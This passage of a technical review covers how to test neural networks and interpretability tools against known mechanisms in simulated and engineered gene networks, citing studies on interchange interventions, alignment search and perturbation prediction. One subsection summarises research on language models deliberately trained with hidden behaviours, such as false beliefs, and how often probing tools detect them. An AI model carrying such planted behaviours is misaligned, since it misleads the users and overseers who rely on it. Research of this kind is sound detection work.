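Harder artificial systems usually have more hidden variables, so average scores are difficult to compare across difficulty levels. None of these studies tracked matches across a series of increasingly difficult gene networks, so the following are recommendations.

The researcher should include the same core variables on every rung and score them separately. Suppose a sparse autoencoder recovers 9 of 10 regulators on the first rung and 24 of 40 on the second. The share has fallen from 90% to 60%, but if the original nine are among the 24, the drop comes from the new regulators. If only four of the nine are, adding regulators has made the original ones harder for the network to represent or for the sparse autoencoder to recover. The new regulators should also be about as common and as strong as the old ones, because rarity alone would lower a rung's score.

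A sparse autoencoder with too few features can still get a perfect one-to-one score on SynthSAEBench, because the score averages over the smaller of two lists, the learned features and the true ones. If 4,096 learned features perfectly matched 4,096 of the 16,384 true ones, the score would be 1, with three-quarters of the true features missing. The researcher should also report the share of identifiable variables recovered, and increase the number of learned features as the number of variables grows.

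Finally, both chance and the best possible score change from rung to rung. One solution is to place each score on a scale from the null comparison to the ideal observer's score:

adjusted score = (score − null) / (ideal − null)

If the first rung has a score of 0.60, a null of 0.20 and an ideal of 0.80, its adjusted score is 0.67. If the next rung has a score of 0.50, a null of 0.10 and an ideal of 0.60, its adjusted score is 0.80. The raw score is lower on the second rung, but the adjusted score is higher because the match is closer to the best the data allow.

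## Testing the representation by intervening on the neural network

To test whether the neural network uses the information that a probe or sparse autoencoder has found, researchers change the activity that seems to carry that information and check whether the output changes as it should under the true mechanism. Tubiana and colleagues did a simple version of this by fixing two hidden units in their protein network. The studies in this section used language models and small logic networks, so the recommendation to apply their methods to simulated cells goes beyond what they tested.

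### Swapping one variable between two runs

Suppose gene C is on only when regulators A and B are both present, and a neural network predicts C from the state of the cell. The researcher has found a part of the network, perhaps a single unit, that seems to represent whether B is present. An interchange intervention tests this in four steps:

1. Run the network on a cell that has A but not B. This is the base run, and the network predicts that C is off.
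2. Run the network on another cell, called the source, that does have B. Save the activity of the part that seems to represent B.
3. Repeat the base run, but overwrite that part with the saved activity and let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Ask the true mechanism what happens in a cell that has A from the base and B from the source. C should be on, so the network's prediction should switch from off to on.

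In the simplest network that could do this, one unit is 1 when A is present and another is 1 when B is present. The network adds the two units, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. It computes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 in the base run and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 after the swap.

The choice of source cell matters because if the source has both regulators, C is already on, and the swap could succeed only because the copied part contains the network's final prediction for C. If the source has only B, C is off in both runs, so the swap can turn it on only if the network combines A from one run with B from the other.

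| Base cell | Source cell | Result if the part represents B | Result if the part holds the finished answer for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | B only | On | Off |
| A only | A and B | On | On |
| A and B | A only | Off | Off |
| A and B | B only | On | Off |
| Neither | A and B | Off | On |

### Scoring the swaps

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines as the proportion of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's.

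A high score can be misleading. With two regulators there are four kinds of cell and 16 possible pairs, and the swap should change C in only four of them. A part that the network never uses would therefore score 75%, because swapping it leaves C unchanged. A part that holds the finished answer for C would also score 75%. Scoring the two groups of pairs separately tells them apart:

| What the part represents | Pairs where C should change | Pairs where C should stay the same |
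|---|---|---|
| B | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Nothing the network uses | 0 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| The finished answer for C | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 |

Most simulated genes have a continuous level of activity. For these genes, the researcher can either choose a tolerance in advance or report how closely the sizes of the network's changes follow those of the mechanism.

### Distributed alignment search

A network can spread a variable across several units. Suppose one unit holds A + B and another holds A − B, where A and B are 1 if present and 0 if absent. A cell with only A gives (1, 1), and a cell with only B gives (1, −1). Copying the first unit's value from the B-only cell into the A-only cell changes nothing. Copying the second unit's value gives (1, −1), which adds B but also removes A. Neither swap switches C on, although the network represents both regulators perfectly.

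The swap works if the researcher copies the activity along a direction instead of the activity of a single unit. B corresponds to the direction in which the first unit rises and the second falls by the same amount. Copying only the activity along that direction turns (1, 1) into (2, 0), the pattern for a cell with both regulators.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that the method searches over rotated versions of the network's activity instead of individual units. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of directions to swap. The program starts with random directions, performs many swaps, measures how far the outputs are from the mechanism's answers, and adjusts the directions to reduce the error. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then scores the directions on new pairs of cells.

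Unlike a linear probe, which is used to look for a direction from which B can be read, distributed alignment search is used to look for one through which B can be changed. The researcher can also swap a feature from a sparse autoencoder to test whether the network uses it. However, distributed alignment search optimises the directions to pass the same test that will serve as evidence, which leads to several of the objections below.

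### Incompatible explanations can pass the same test

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and calculated XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. XOR can be calculated in several ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" uses different intermediate variables from "A without B, or B without A".

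They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to parts of the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. They also found 85 smaller circuits within the network that could calculate XOR on their own. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways.

The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of perfect matches from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

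The researcher wants to know whether one particular mechanism is inside the network. An explanation that isn't unique doesn't help much with that, though it may be enough for an engineer if it lets people predict and control the network.

Training a network on XOR alone constrains it very little. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although it did not fall significantly further beyond four functions. A network that must predict dozens of genes under many perturbations is much more constrained, but more than one explanation may still fit it.

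The researcher should therefore test rival mechanisms the same way. In the earlier three-gene system, the rival is that gene 1 acts on gene 3 directly. If the network represents this rival, overwriting its representation of gene 2 should leave its prediction for gene 3 unchanged. A score of 0.95 for the true mechanism is weak evidence that the network represents it if the rival scores 0.94.

### Flexible alignments can fit almost any network

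Distributed alignment search normally considers only straight directions, so it could miss a gene that the network represents in a more complicated way. Allowing curved alignments would cover such cases, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no limit on the alignment, any algorithm can be matched to any neural network that solves the task.

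The proof's main further assumptions are that every input produces a different pattern of activity in each layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has a pattern that produces it. An unlimited alignment can then do the calculation itself, like a lookup table. It identifies the inputs that the swapped pieces came from, looks up the algorithm's answer and chooses a pattern of activity that makes the network give that answer.

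Their experiments went beyond the proof by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, the network received two pairs of items and had to answer yes if the items matched in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The most flexible alignment reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights. In another task, a language model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, and flexible alignments reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models.

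When Sutter and colleagues fitted one of these alignments on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. Linear alignments followed the language model's progress during training more closely, and came near a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. Both findings support using linear alignments and testing them on unfamiliar cases, but neither provides a principled rule for how flexible an alignment should be.

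For simulated cells, the researcher could fit the alignment on some combinations of regulators and test it on others. As with probes, running the same procedure on an untrained network gives a baseline.

#### Linear alignments can also mislead

Suppose a network has a unit that is 1 when regulator D is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later part of the network uses this unit. The network predicts that C is on if a second unit is positive and off otherwise. The base cell has activity (−1, −0.5), and the source cell, which differs only in having D, has activity (1, −0.5). C is off in both.

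Now suppose the alignment uses the diagonal direction, along which both units rise equally. Copying the source's activity along this direction adds 1 to each unit, giving (0, 0.5), and C switches on. D then appears to control C, although the network never uses D to predict C.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call such a result a parasite feature. They found parasite features in language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear alignments only slightly more flexible than rotations.

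A generator can produce two cells that differ only in D, which makes this easy to check. The researcher copies the entire layer from the source cell instead of one direction. In the example, the second unit stays at −0.5 and C stays off. If copying part of a layer changes the output but copying all of it does not, the alignment has probably joined two unrelated directions. A full test should include both matched cells for this check and cells that differ in both regulators for the earlier check for a finished answer.

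### States the network never meets

A swap can also create a combination of activities that never occurs in an ordinary run. Suppose A always activates B in the generator, and every unperturbed cell with B also has A. Copying the activity for "B present" into a run on a cell without A then puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, and its response may reveal little about how it handles ordinary cells.

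*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how the swap can activate hidden pathways, parts of a network that are inactive on ordinary inputs but affect the output during an intervention. The network may then produce the right answer by a route it does not normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026) measured the problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence and became active only when an intervention pushed their input above its normal maximum. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions depended on them.

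The researchers ran about 1.4 million interventions. One task was to predict "he" or "she" from the subject of a sentence. When distributed alignment search could use hidden pathways that pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, those pathways accounted for most of the decision in 81–100% of the cases where the search succeeded. The search selected interventions because they changed the output, whether or not they used the network's ordinary computation.

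Two common measures of how far the altered activity lies from ordinary activity did worse than guessing at identifying the misleading successes on this task, scoring 0.21 to 0.46 where 0.5 is chance. Liu and Chen developed a test that instead restricts each neuron in later layers to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual. A more elaborate version helped in some of these latter cases but not all.

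Hidden pathways may be uncommon in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% for one task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only when the search could not use the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The test could also have missed pathways whose neurons all stay in range.

A researcher with a generator can check the swap more directly by simulating the cell it is meant to imitate. After copying B into a cell with A, the researcher simulates a cell that really has both regulators, runs the network on it and compares the two patterns of activity. In the example with A + B and A − B, both patterns are (2, 0). If no ordinary cell has the required combination, a perturbation can often create one, and the researcher can include such cells in training.

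### Backup pathways

An intervention can also fail when the neural network uses the variable. Suppose the network stores B in two places and treats B as present if either copy indicates that it is. Copying "B present" into one place will switch C on in a cell that has A. Copying "B absent" into the same place will not switch C off, because the other copy is unchanged. The researcher should therefore test both changes, and overwrite several candidate places together, before concluding that the network doesn't use B. Redundant regulators cause the same problem in a gene network.

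Sometimes a backup becomes active only when the main part stops working, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose the main part adds 3 to the prediction for C, and the backup normally adds nothing but adds 2 when the main part is switched off. Switching off the main part then lowers the prediction by only 1. If the researcher also holds the backup at its normal value of zero, the prediction drops by the full 3.

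The first number is the main part's total effect within the neural network, and the second is its direct effect. Both are worth reporting, because holding the backup fixed puts the network in another state it would not normally reach.

### Calibrating the tools on known networks

If a test fails, the problem may be the tool. The researcher can investigate this by using the same tool on neural networks whose internal workings are known.

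The simplest test cases are networks with weights set by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) provide a collection of these in *XAI-Units*, including one that calculates "A and B", each paired with suitable artificial data. They designed the collection to test attribution methods, and it exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of them. A researcher should rule out such errors before drawing conclusions about biology.

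Tracr builds larger networks by calculating weights that carry out a program. The researcher writes the program in a simple language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. For gene C, the program would record whether A and B are each present and combine the two results. The researcher knows where the network stores each variable, so a tool that can't find B has failed. But weights built this way are much tidier than trained weights.

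InterpBench comes closer to ordinary networks by training transformers to follow a chosen circuit. It builds on interchange intervention training, which *CAuSE* (2025) describes as making intervening on a network's neurons have the same effects as intervening on the corresponding variables in a causal model. Each training step swaps activity between two runs and adjusts the weights if the output differs from the circuit's. InterpBench also penalises the network if parts outside the circuit affect the output.

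The same method could provide two controls for a study of simulated cells: one neural network trained to follow the true gene network, and another trained to use a shortcut, such as predicting gene C by multiplying gene B by 1.5. A good interpretability tool should find the true mechanism only in the first. Because the training directly rewards passing interchange interventions, these controls test probes and sparse autoencoders more stringently than they test the interventions themselves.

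#### The Sparse Transformer

The researcher knows the algorithm in a Tracr network, but only the units that carry out the calculation in the Sparse Transformer. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained this five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons in its main processing block, but only the eight strongest can be active at a time.

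This limit makes the neurons easier to interpret. Another language model wrote a description of what activates each neuron, then used it to judge whether the neuron would be active on new text. These judgments were right 87% of the time for the Sparse Transformer and 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the correct word at least 95% of the probability the full model gave it. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

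Each block's output is a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron, so researchers can check whether a tool recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a block's output from that same output, with a transcoder, a similar network that predicts the output from the block's input. On average, the closest match to each true vector had a similarity of 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder, where 1 means the same direction.

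The sparse autoencoder did poorly even though it had the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. The transcoder did better in every variation tested, so it is worth including in a study of simulated cells.

#### The model organism lottery

Calibration results can depend heavily on how the test network was trained. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 "model organisms", language models deliberately trained to behave unusually, from two base models with about a billion parameters each. Each model organism learned one of three behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in discussions of the military.

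They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They trained another 96 models to imitate the outputs of existing ones (distillation). They tested several tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The table shows how often it led to a correct identification of the behaviour.

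| How the model learned the behaviour | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the behaviour built into the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average | 16.3% |
| Distillation from models trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from models trained on documents about the behaviour | 21.7% |
| Distillation from models trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

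No simple rule predicted which models would be easy to interpret. The ranking of training methods usually changed with the behaviour or base model. Adding an equal amount of unrelated training data substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, at least for the cake-baking models, so chance differences in training probably don't explain the wide range of results.

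These models have known behaviours but not known circuits, and activation oracles are designed for language models, so the percentages don't apply directly to simulated biology. They still suggest that success on one kind of test network is not enough to validate a tool. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models built in many different ways.

For simulated cells, the researcher could vary the architecture, the training data, and whether training enforces the chosen circuit from the start or only after an ordinary training phase. Distillation is less suitable here because a network trained to imitate another's outputs may calculate them differently, in which case its mechanism would be unknown.

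### Telling the possible failures apart

A failed match could mean that the neural network didn't learn the mechanism, that the tool missed it, or that the training data weren't sufficient to identify it. Three results help distinguish these explanations.

- **Prediction** measures how well the network predicts perturbations left out of its training, including some on which the likely shortcuts fail.
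- **The representation test** is the interchange intervention, on new cells and with all the checks above. It passes if the true mechanism clearly beats its rivals and the null comparison.
- **Calibration** passes if the tool finds the mechanism in several kinds of network known to use it and rejects it in networks known to use something else.

When a target is unidentifiable from the training data, networks trained from different seeds may give different answers. For example, a network trained only on unperturbed cells from the earlier chain X → Y → Z has no basis for predicting what happens when somebody sets X. The networks could also all give the same wrong answer because they share a design, so the researcher should confirm that the target is unidentifiable by working out which mechanisms fit the training data.

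The table is a recommended guide to the most likely explanation, and more than one problem can occur at once.

| Prediction on new perturbations | Representation test | Calibration | Most likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Pass | Pass | The network learned the tested part of the mechanism | Repeat with new seeds, then move to a harder rung |
| Poor, although the training data determine the answer | Fail | Pass | The network did not learn the mechanism | Change the training, the architecture or the amount of data |
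| Good | Fail | Fail | The tool may have missed the mechanism | Repair or replace the tool and test the same network again |
| Good | Fail | Pass | The network uses another method, or represents the mechanism in a form that calibration did not cover | Test rival mechanisms, look for backups and add new kinds of calibration network |
| Good where all mechanisms that fit the training data agree, unreliable where they disagree | Fail, or a different mechanism passes for each seed | Pass | The data could not determine the target | Remove the target from the answer key, or add perturbations that separate the rivals |
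| Poor | Pass | Pass or fail | The alignment is probably doing the calculation, or the network learned only part of the mechanism | Use a simpler alignment and test it on an untrained network |
| Poor | Fail | Fail | The tool's result is uninformative, and the poor predictions still need explaining | Check that the data determine the answer, then fix the predictions and the tool separately |

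## Carrying a result over to real cells

Researchers test neural networks and interpretability tools on simulated cells in the hope of using them on real ones. For that purpose, a failure in simulation is usually more informative than a success. If a tool can't find a mechanism that the researcher already knows, there is no good reason to trust it on similar problems where the mechanism is unknown. Success shows only that the tool works under the simulation's assumptions, which real cells may not satisfy.

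### What a pass or a failure is worth

Suppose half of all tools work on real cells, and 95% of those pass a test on simulated cells. Suppose 60% of the tools that don't work on real cells also pass, because simulated data are cleaner. With these made-up figures, a tool that passes has only a 61% chance of working on real cells, up from 50%, and a tool that fails has an 11% chance.

Some tools may fail because the simulation is unrealistic. Real cells may contain clues that the generator leaves out, or the simulated data may not match the graph in the answer key, as Samad and colleagues found with SERGIO. If such problems caused 30% of the tools that work on real cells to fail the simulated test, a failure would lower the probability that a tool works on real cells only to 43%.

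A tool's failure in simulation counts heavily against it only if the simulation was no harder than real cells in the ways that affect the tool. The researcher can check this by finding another method that recovers the mechanism from the same data, which proves that the data contained enough information to do so. The researcher can also change the feature that seems unrealistic and rerun the test. If a tool fails when 95% of the readings are missing but passes at 70%, its failure at 95% has little bearing on a real dataset that is missing 70%.

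### An optical experiment with known causes

Researchers can go beyond simulation by taking real measurements from a physical system whose causes they control. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a light tunnel, a chamber with a coloured lamp at one end and a camera behind two rotating polarising filters. The known causes are the five settings: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles of the two filters. The light that gets through is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between the filters, so turning them 60 degrees apart cuts it to a quarter of what passes when they are aligned.

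Researchers tested three methods of causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden causes from raw data such as images. They ran each method on real data from the tunnel and on data from a simple, noise-free simulation of it.

The contrastive method compares ordinary images with images taken after a shift in one setting. On 60,000 simulated images, it recovered the settings with an average correlation of 0.89. On real images, the correlation was 0.29, and five runs from different random starts produced very different causal graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise from the flickering lamp and the sensors, because the method's code assumes that the same settings always produce the same image.

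The other two methods did badly even in simulation. CITRIS follows the settings over time and is told which one the researchers changed at each step. The R² between its variables and the matching settings was 0.12 in simulation and 0.09 on real data. The multiview method compares two kinds of measurement and should keep only the settings that affect both. When given the images and a sensor reading of one filter's angle, it barely favoured that angle over the other settings.

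The contrastive method's success in simulation didn't carry over, while the other two methods' failures did. Three methods are too few to establish a rule, though, and Gamella and colleagues found that implementation details drastically affected some of the results. The researchers also chose the causal links among the settings, so the experiment tests only the step from causes to measurements, not whether a method's assumptions about gene regulation are realistic.

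### Gene circuits built in living cells

Biologists can also build a small gene network inside a living cell and know its links from the design. In 2009, Cantone and colleagues built one, called IRMA, in baker's yeast to test methods of inferring gene networks. They attached each of five genes to a stretch of DNA that responds to one or more of the others, which created several feedback loops. The network switched on when they moved the yeast from glucose to galactose and off when they moved it back.

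The design specified which genes controlled which and whether each link was activating or repressing, but not the strengths of the links or the delays between steps. Cantone and colleagues had to estimate these from measurements. One of the links acts between proteins, with Gal80 blocking Gal4 unless galactose is present, so RNA measurements show it only through its effects on other genes. The circuit was meant to be isolated from the yeast's own genes, but complete isolation can never be guaranteed in a living cell.

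Methods based on differential equations and on Bayesian networks recovered only some of the circuit's true links from these data. Five genes have only 20 possible directed links between them, so this circuit was far easier to infer than the gene network of a human cell.

The repressilator, which Elowitz and Leibler built in *E. coli* in 2000, is a ring of three genes, each repressing the next. Such a ring can either oscillate or settle into a steady state, depending on its reaction rates, and only about 40% of the bacteria visibly oscillated. Knowing which genes repress which is therefore not enough to predict how the circuit behaves. An engineered circuit can be used to check the links, directions and signs that a model infers, but usually not the strengths or full rules. Because it is only one small gene network, it is better suited to testing a tool than to training a large neural network.

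### Attention in models trained on real cells

In human cells, researchers have no gene network of their own design to check a tool against, but they can still test whether its output helps predict the results of perturbations. Kendiukhov, whose simulated test of attention scores was circular, also tested the scores extensively on real cells. The main dataset was a screen of more than 640,000 cells from K562, a leukaemia cell line, in which experimenters had reduced the activity of 2,024 genes, one at a time.

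For 280 of these perturbations, he ranked the other genes by Geneformer's attention between each gene and the perturbed one. He then measured the probability that a gene that responded to the perturbation ranked above one that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking | K562 (leukaemia) | RPE1 (retinal cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Plain correlation | 0.70 | 0.66 |
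| The gene's own variance | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Ranking genes by variance gives the same order whichever gene the experimenters perturb, so the ranking contains no information about which gene regulates which. It probably works because some genes respond to many perturbations. Any method for finding links between genes should beat it, but attention did not.

To test whether attention adds information that variance lacks, Kendiukhov trained a predictor on three properties of each gene (its average activity, variance and share of zero readings). This predictor scored 0.895 on K562, and adding attention changed the score by less than 0.001. The test included about 560,000 pairs of genes, so even a small improvement should have been visible. The result was the same in RPE1, where attention had looked better than correlation.

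He also disabled parts of Geneformer. Disabling the 50 attention components that best matched known regulatory links did not significantly change the score, while disabling 20 random ones lowered it from 0.704 to 0.697. Some of his other null results are less informative. Disabling all the attention components in layer 14 left the score at exactly 0.704, which is also the score for attention in layer 13. If he took the score from layer 13, changes to a later layer could not have affected it.

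Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, a realistic case with known causal links that the same analysis can recover. The two control networks suggested earlier, one trained to follow a known gene network and the other to use a shortcut, could provide this control. If the analysis found causal links only in the first, its failure to find them in Geneformer would be much stronger evidence that Geneformer hasn't learned them.

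The evidence against attention also doesn't rule out regulatory information elsewhere in these models. *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined how scGPT represents each gene. In the earliest layer, a three-dimensional subspace placed regulators closer to their known targets than to other genes. The score was only about 0.60, but some of the signal remained after Kendiukhov removed the effect of genes being active together. The signal faded in deeper layers. The finding came from an automated search through 183 hypotheses, so it needs to be repeated on new data.

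### Simple baselines for predicting perturbations

A model that has learned the mechanism should accurately predict the effects of perturbations it has never seen. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven neural networks, including scGPT and Geneformer, with very simple predictors.

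One test used K562 cells in which experimenters had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The seven networks trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. They were compared with a simple additive baseline, which sums the separate effects of the two genes. If activating gene A raises some gene's log activity by 1 and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the baseline, which used no data from pairs.

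The additive baseline by definition can't predict interactions, where the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found about 5,000 interactions among 124,000 possible ones. None of the networks was better at identifying them than a baseline that always predicts no change from unperturbed cells.

In another test, the networks had to predict the effects of perturbing single genes that were not perturbed in the training data. None consistently beat a linear model, or even the average of the training perturbations. The best predictor was a linear model trained on perturbation data from a different cell line. Pretraining on large collections of mostly unperturbed cells helped only slightly more than giving the genes random codes. This fits the earlier point that data from unperturbed cells often can't determine the direction of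 a link, though the poor results could have other causes.

Later comparisons have mostly found similar weaknesses:

- *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) reports that all the models it evaluated could approximate a perturbed cell's overall activity, but predicted the change from an unperturbed cell only modestly. Most genes barely respond to most perturbations, so a model can get the overall pattern right by copying the unperturbed cell.
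- *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a benchmark that asks for the cause of an observed response in a cell line left out of training. scGPT and two other models designed to predict effects from causes did little better than chance.
- *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) found that the models it studied were reliable only when the response resembled one seen in training. A benchmark score therefore depends largely on how many of the test perturbations have such a counterpart.

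Some results favour neural networks. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that linear models using gene representations from scGPT or scFoundation beat the average of the training perturbations, so those representations contain some useful information. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) reports that a neural network with a more structured representation outperformed several simple baselines, including random forests. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that foundation models do better on the measures used in some newer benchmarks, and describes the question as open.

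In the study of the decoder bottleneck, replacing a neural network's internal direction for one perturbation with the direction for another also made the network predict the second perturbation's response. The network therefore uses these directions, but it could be using them to look up familiar responses without calculating how an effect spreads from gene to gene.

The simple baselines contain no gene network, so matching their prediction scores is not evidence that a neural network has learned one. Researchers working with real cells should therefore search a neural network for a mechanism only if it predicts better than these baselines.

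### Training on simulated cells and testing on real screens

If training on simulated gene networks teaches a neural network something general about regulation, it should improve predictions for real cells. Sextro and colleagues tested this with MapPFN, which learns from many simulated networks and receives example knockouts from the system it has to predict. They used 50 genes from a screen of about 218,000 melanoma cells and 50 from a screen of about 20,000 leukaemia cells.

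The table shows how well each method identified the genes whose activity changed, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. The ceiling is the score from using real perturbed cells as the prediction.

| Method | Melanoma | Leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting no change | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Linear baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Best competing neural network | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| MapPFN, trained only on simulation | 0.34 | 0.13 |
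| MapPFN, trained only on real cells | 0.09 | Not reported |
| MapPFN, trained on simulation, then real cells | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.86 |

On melanoma, training on simulated cells before real ones raised the score to 0.62, from 0.09 with real cells alone. A model trained only on simulated cells identified many of the right genes but predicted their activity poorly. Its average error was 0.32, compared with 0.11 for predicting no change. Fine-tuning on real cells reduced the error to 0.09.

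Almost nothing carried over to the leukaemia data. When trained only on simulations, MapPFN predicted effects nearly twice as large as the real ones, and even after fine-tuning it did barely better than predicting no change. Sextro and colleagues suggest that the choice of genes explains this. Only 23 of the 50 genes were perturbation targets and the rest were downstream markers, whereas the genes in the simulations and the melanoma data belonged to a shared regulatory system.

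The melanoma result doesn't establish that MapPFN learned about causal mechanisms from the simulations. It may have learned something more general, such as how to compare two groups of cells or what sequencing noise looks like. Pretraining another copy on the same simulated cells, but with the knockout results swapped between gene networks, would test this. If that copy did nearly as well after fine-tuning, the simulated mechanisms would explain little of the improvement.

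Removing the matching between simulated cells before and after a knockout lowered the melanoma score of the version trained only on simulation from 0.34 to 0.08. Sextro and colleagues also note that MapPFN depends on the design of its simulations, which needs more systematic testing, and that those simulations cover only complete knockouts of single genes.

#### PerturbPFN

In *PerturbPFN*, Gao, Hernández-Lobato and Guo (2026) trained a neural network entirely on simulated drug experiments and tested it on real cells without fine-tuning. PerturbPFN first estimates a causal graph, which genes each drug acts on, and how strong the effects are. It then passes the effects along the graph to predict the cell's response. Because the simulations supplied the correct graphs and drug targets during training, researchers can read the network's estimates directly, without a probe.

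On new simulated systems, it ranked true drug targets above other genes 93% of the time and true links above other pairs 81% of the time. But true links were rare, and only about a third of the links in its final graphs were correct, even when it was given the correct number of links to choose.

The test on real cells used three cell lines and four drugs. PerturbPFN was given the responses to lower doses of a drug and predicted the response to the highest dose. It came second of seven methods, with an average score of 0.84 out of 1, behind a method based on random forests at 0.89. Reusing the response to the nearest lower dose scored 0.60, so PerturbPFN did more than copy the responses it was given. But predicting the effect of a higher dose of a known drug is easier than predicting the effect of an unfamiliar drug.

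Gao and colleagues also tested the graph on its own, using blood samples from 38 donors. Since no complete map of the gene network exists for human cells, the benchmark combines several indirect measures. PerturbPFN had the best score for matching active pathways (0.64, against 0.62 for the next best method) and came close to the best at matching known binding sites. When the benchmark used each graph to select a few regulators and predict their targets' activity, PerturbPFN scored 0.23, against 0.62 for plain correlation. PerturbPFN therefore predicted drug responses well without producing a reliable gene network.

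Gao and colleagues caution that the simulations determine what PerturbPFN's internal variables mean, and that recovering them in simulated systems doesn't guarantee they correspond to mechanisms in real cells. PerturbPFN also assumes the graph has no feedback loops, and it was trained on systems of only 40 to 60 genes.
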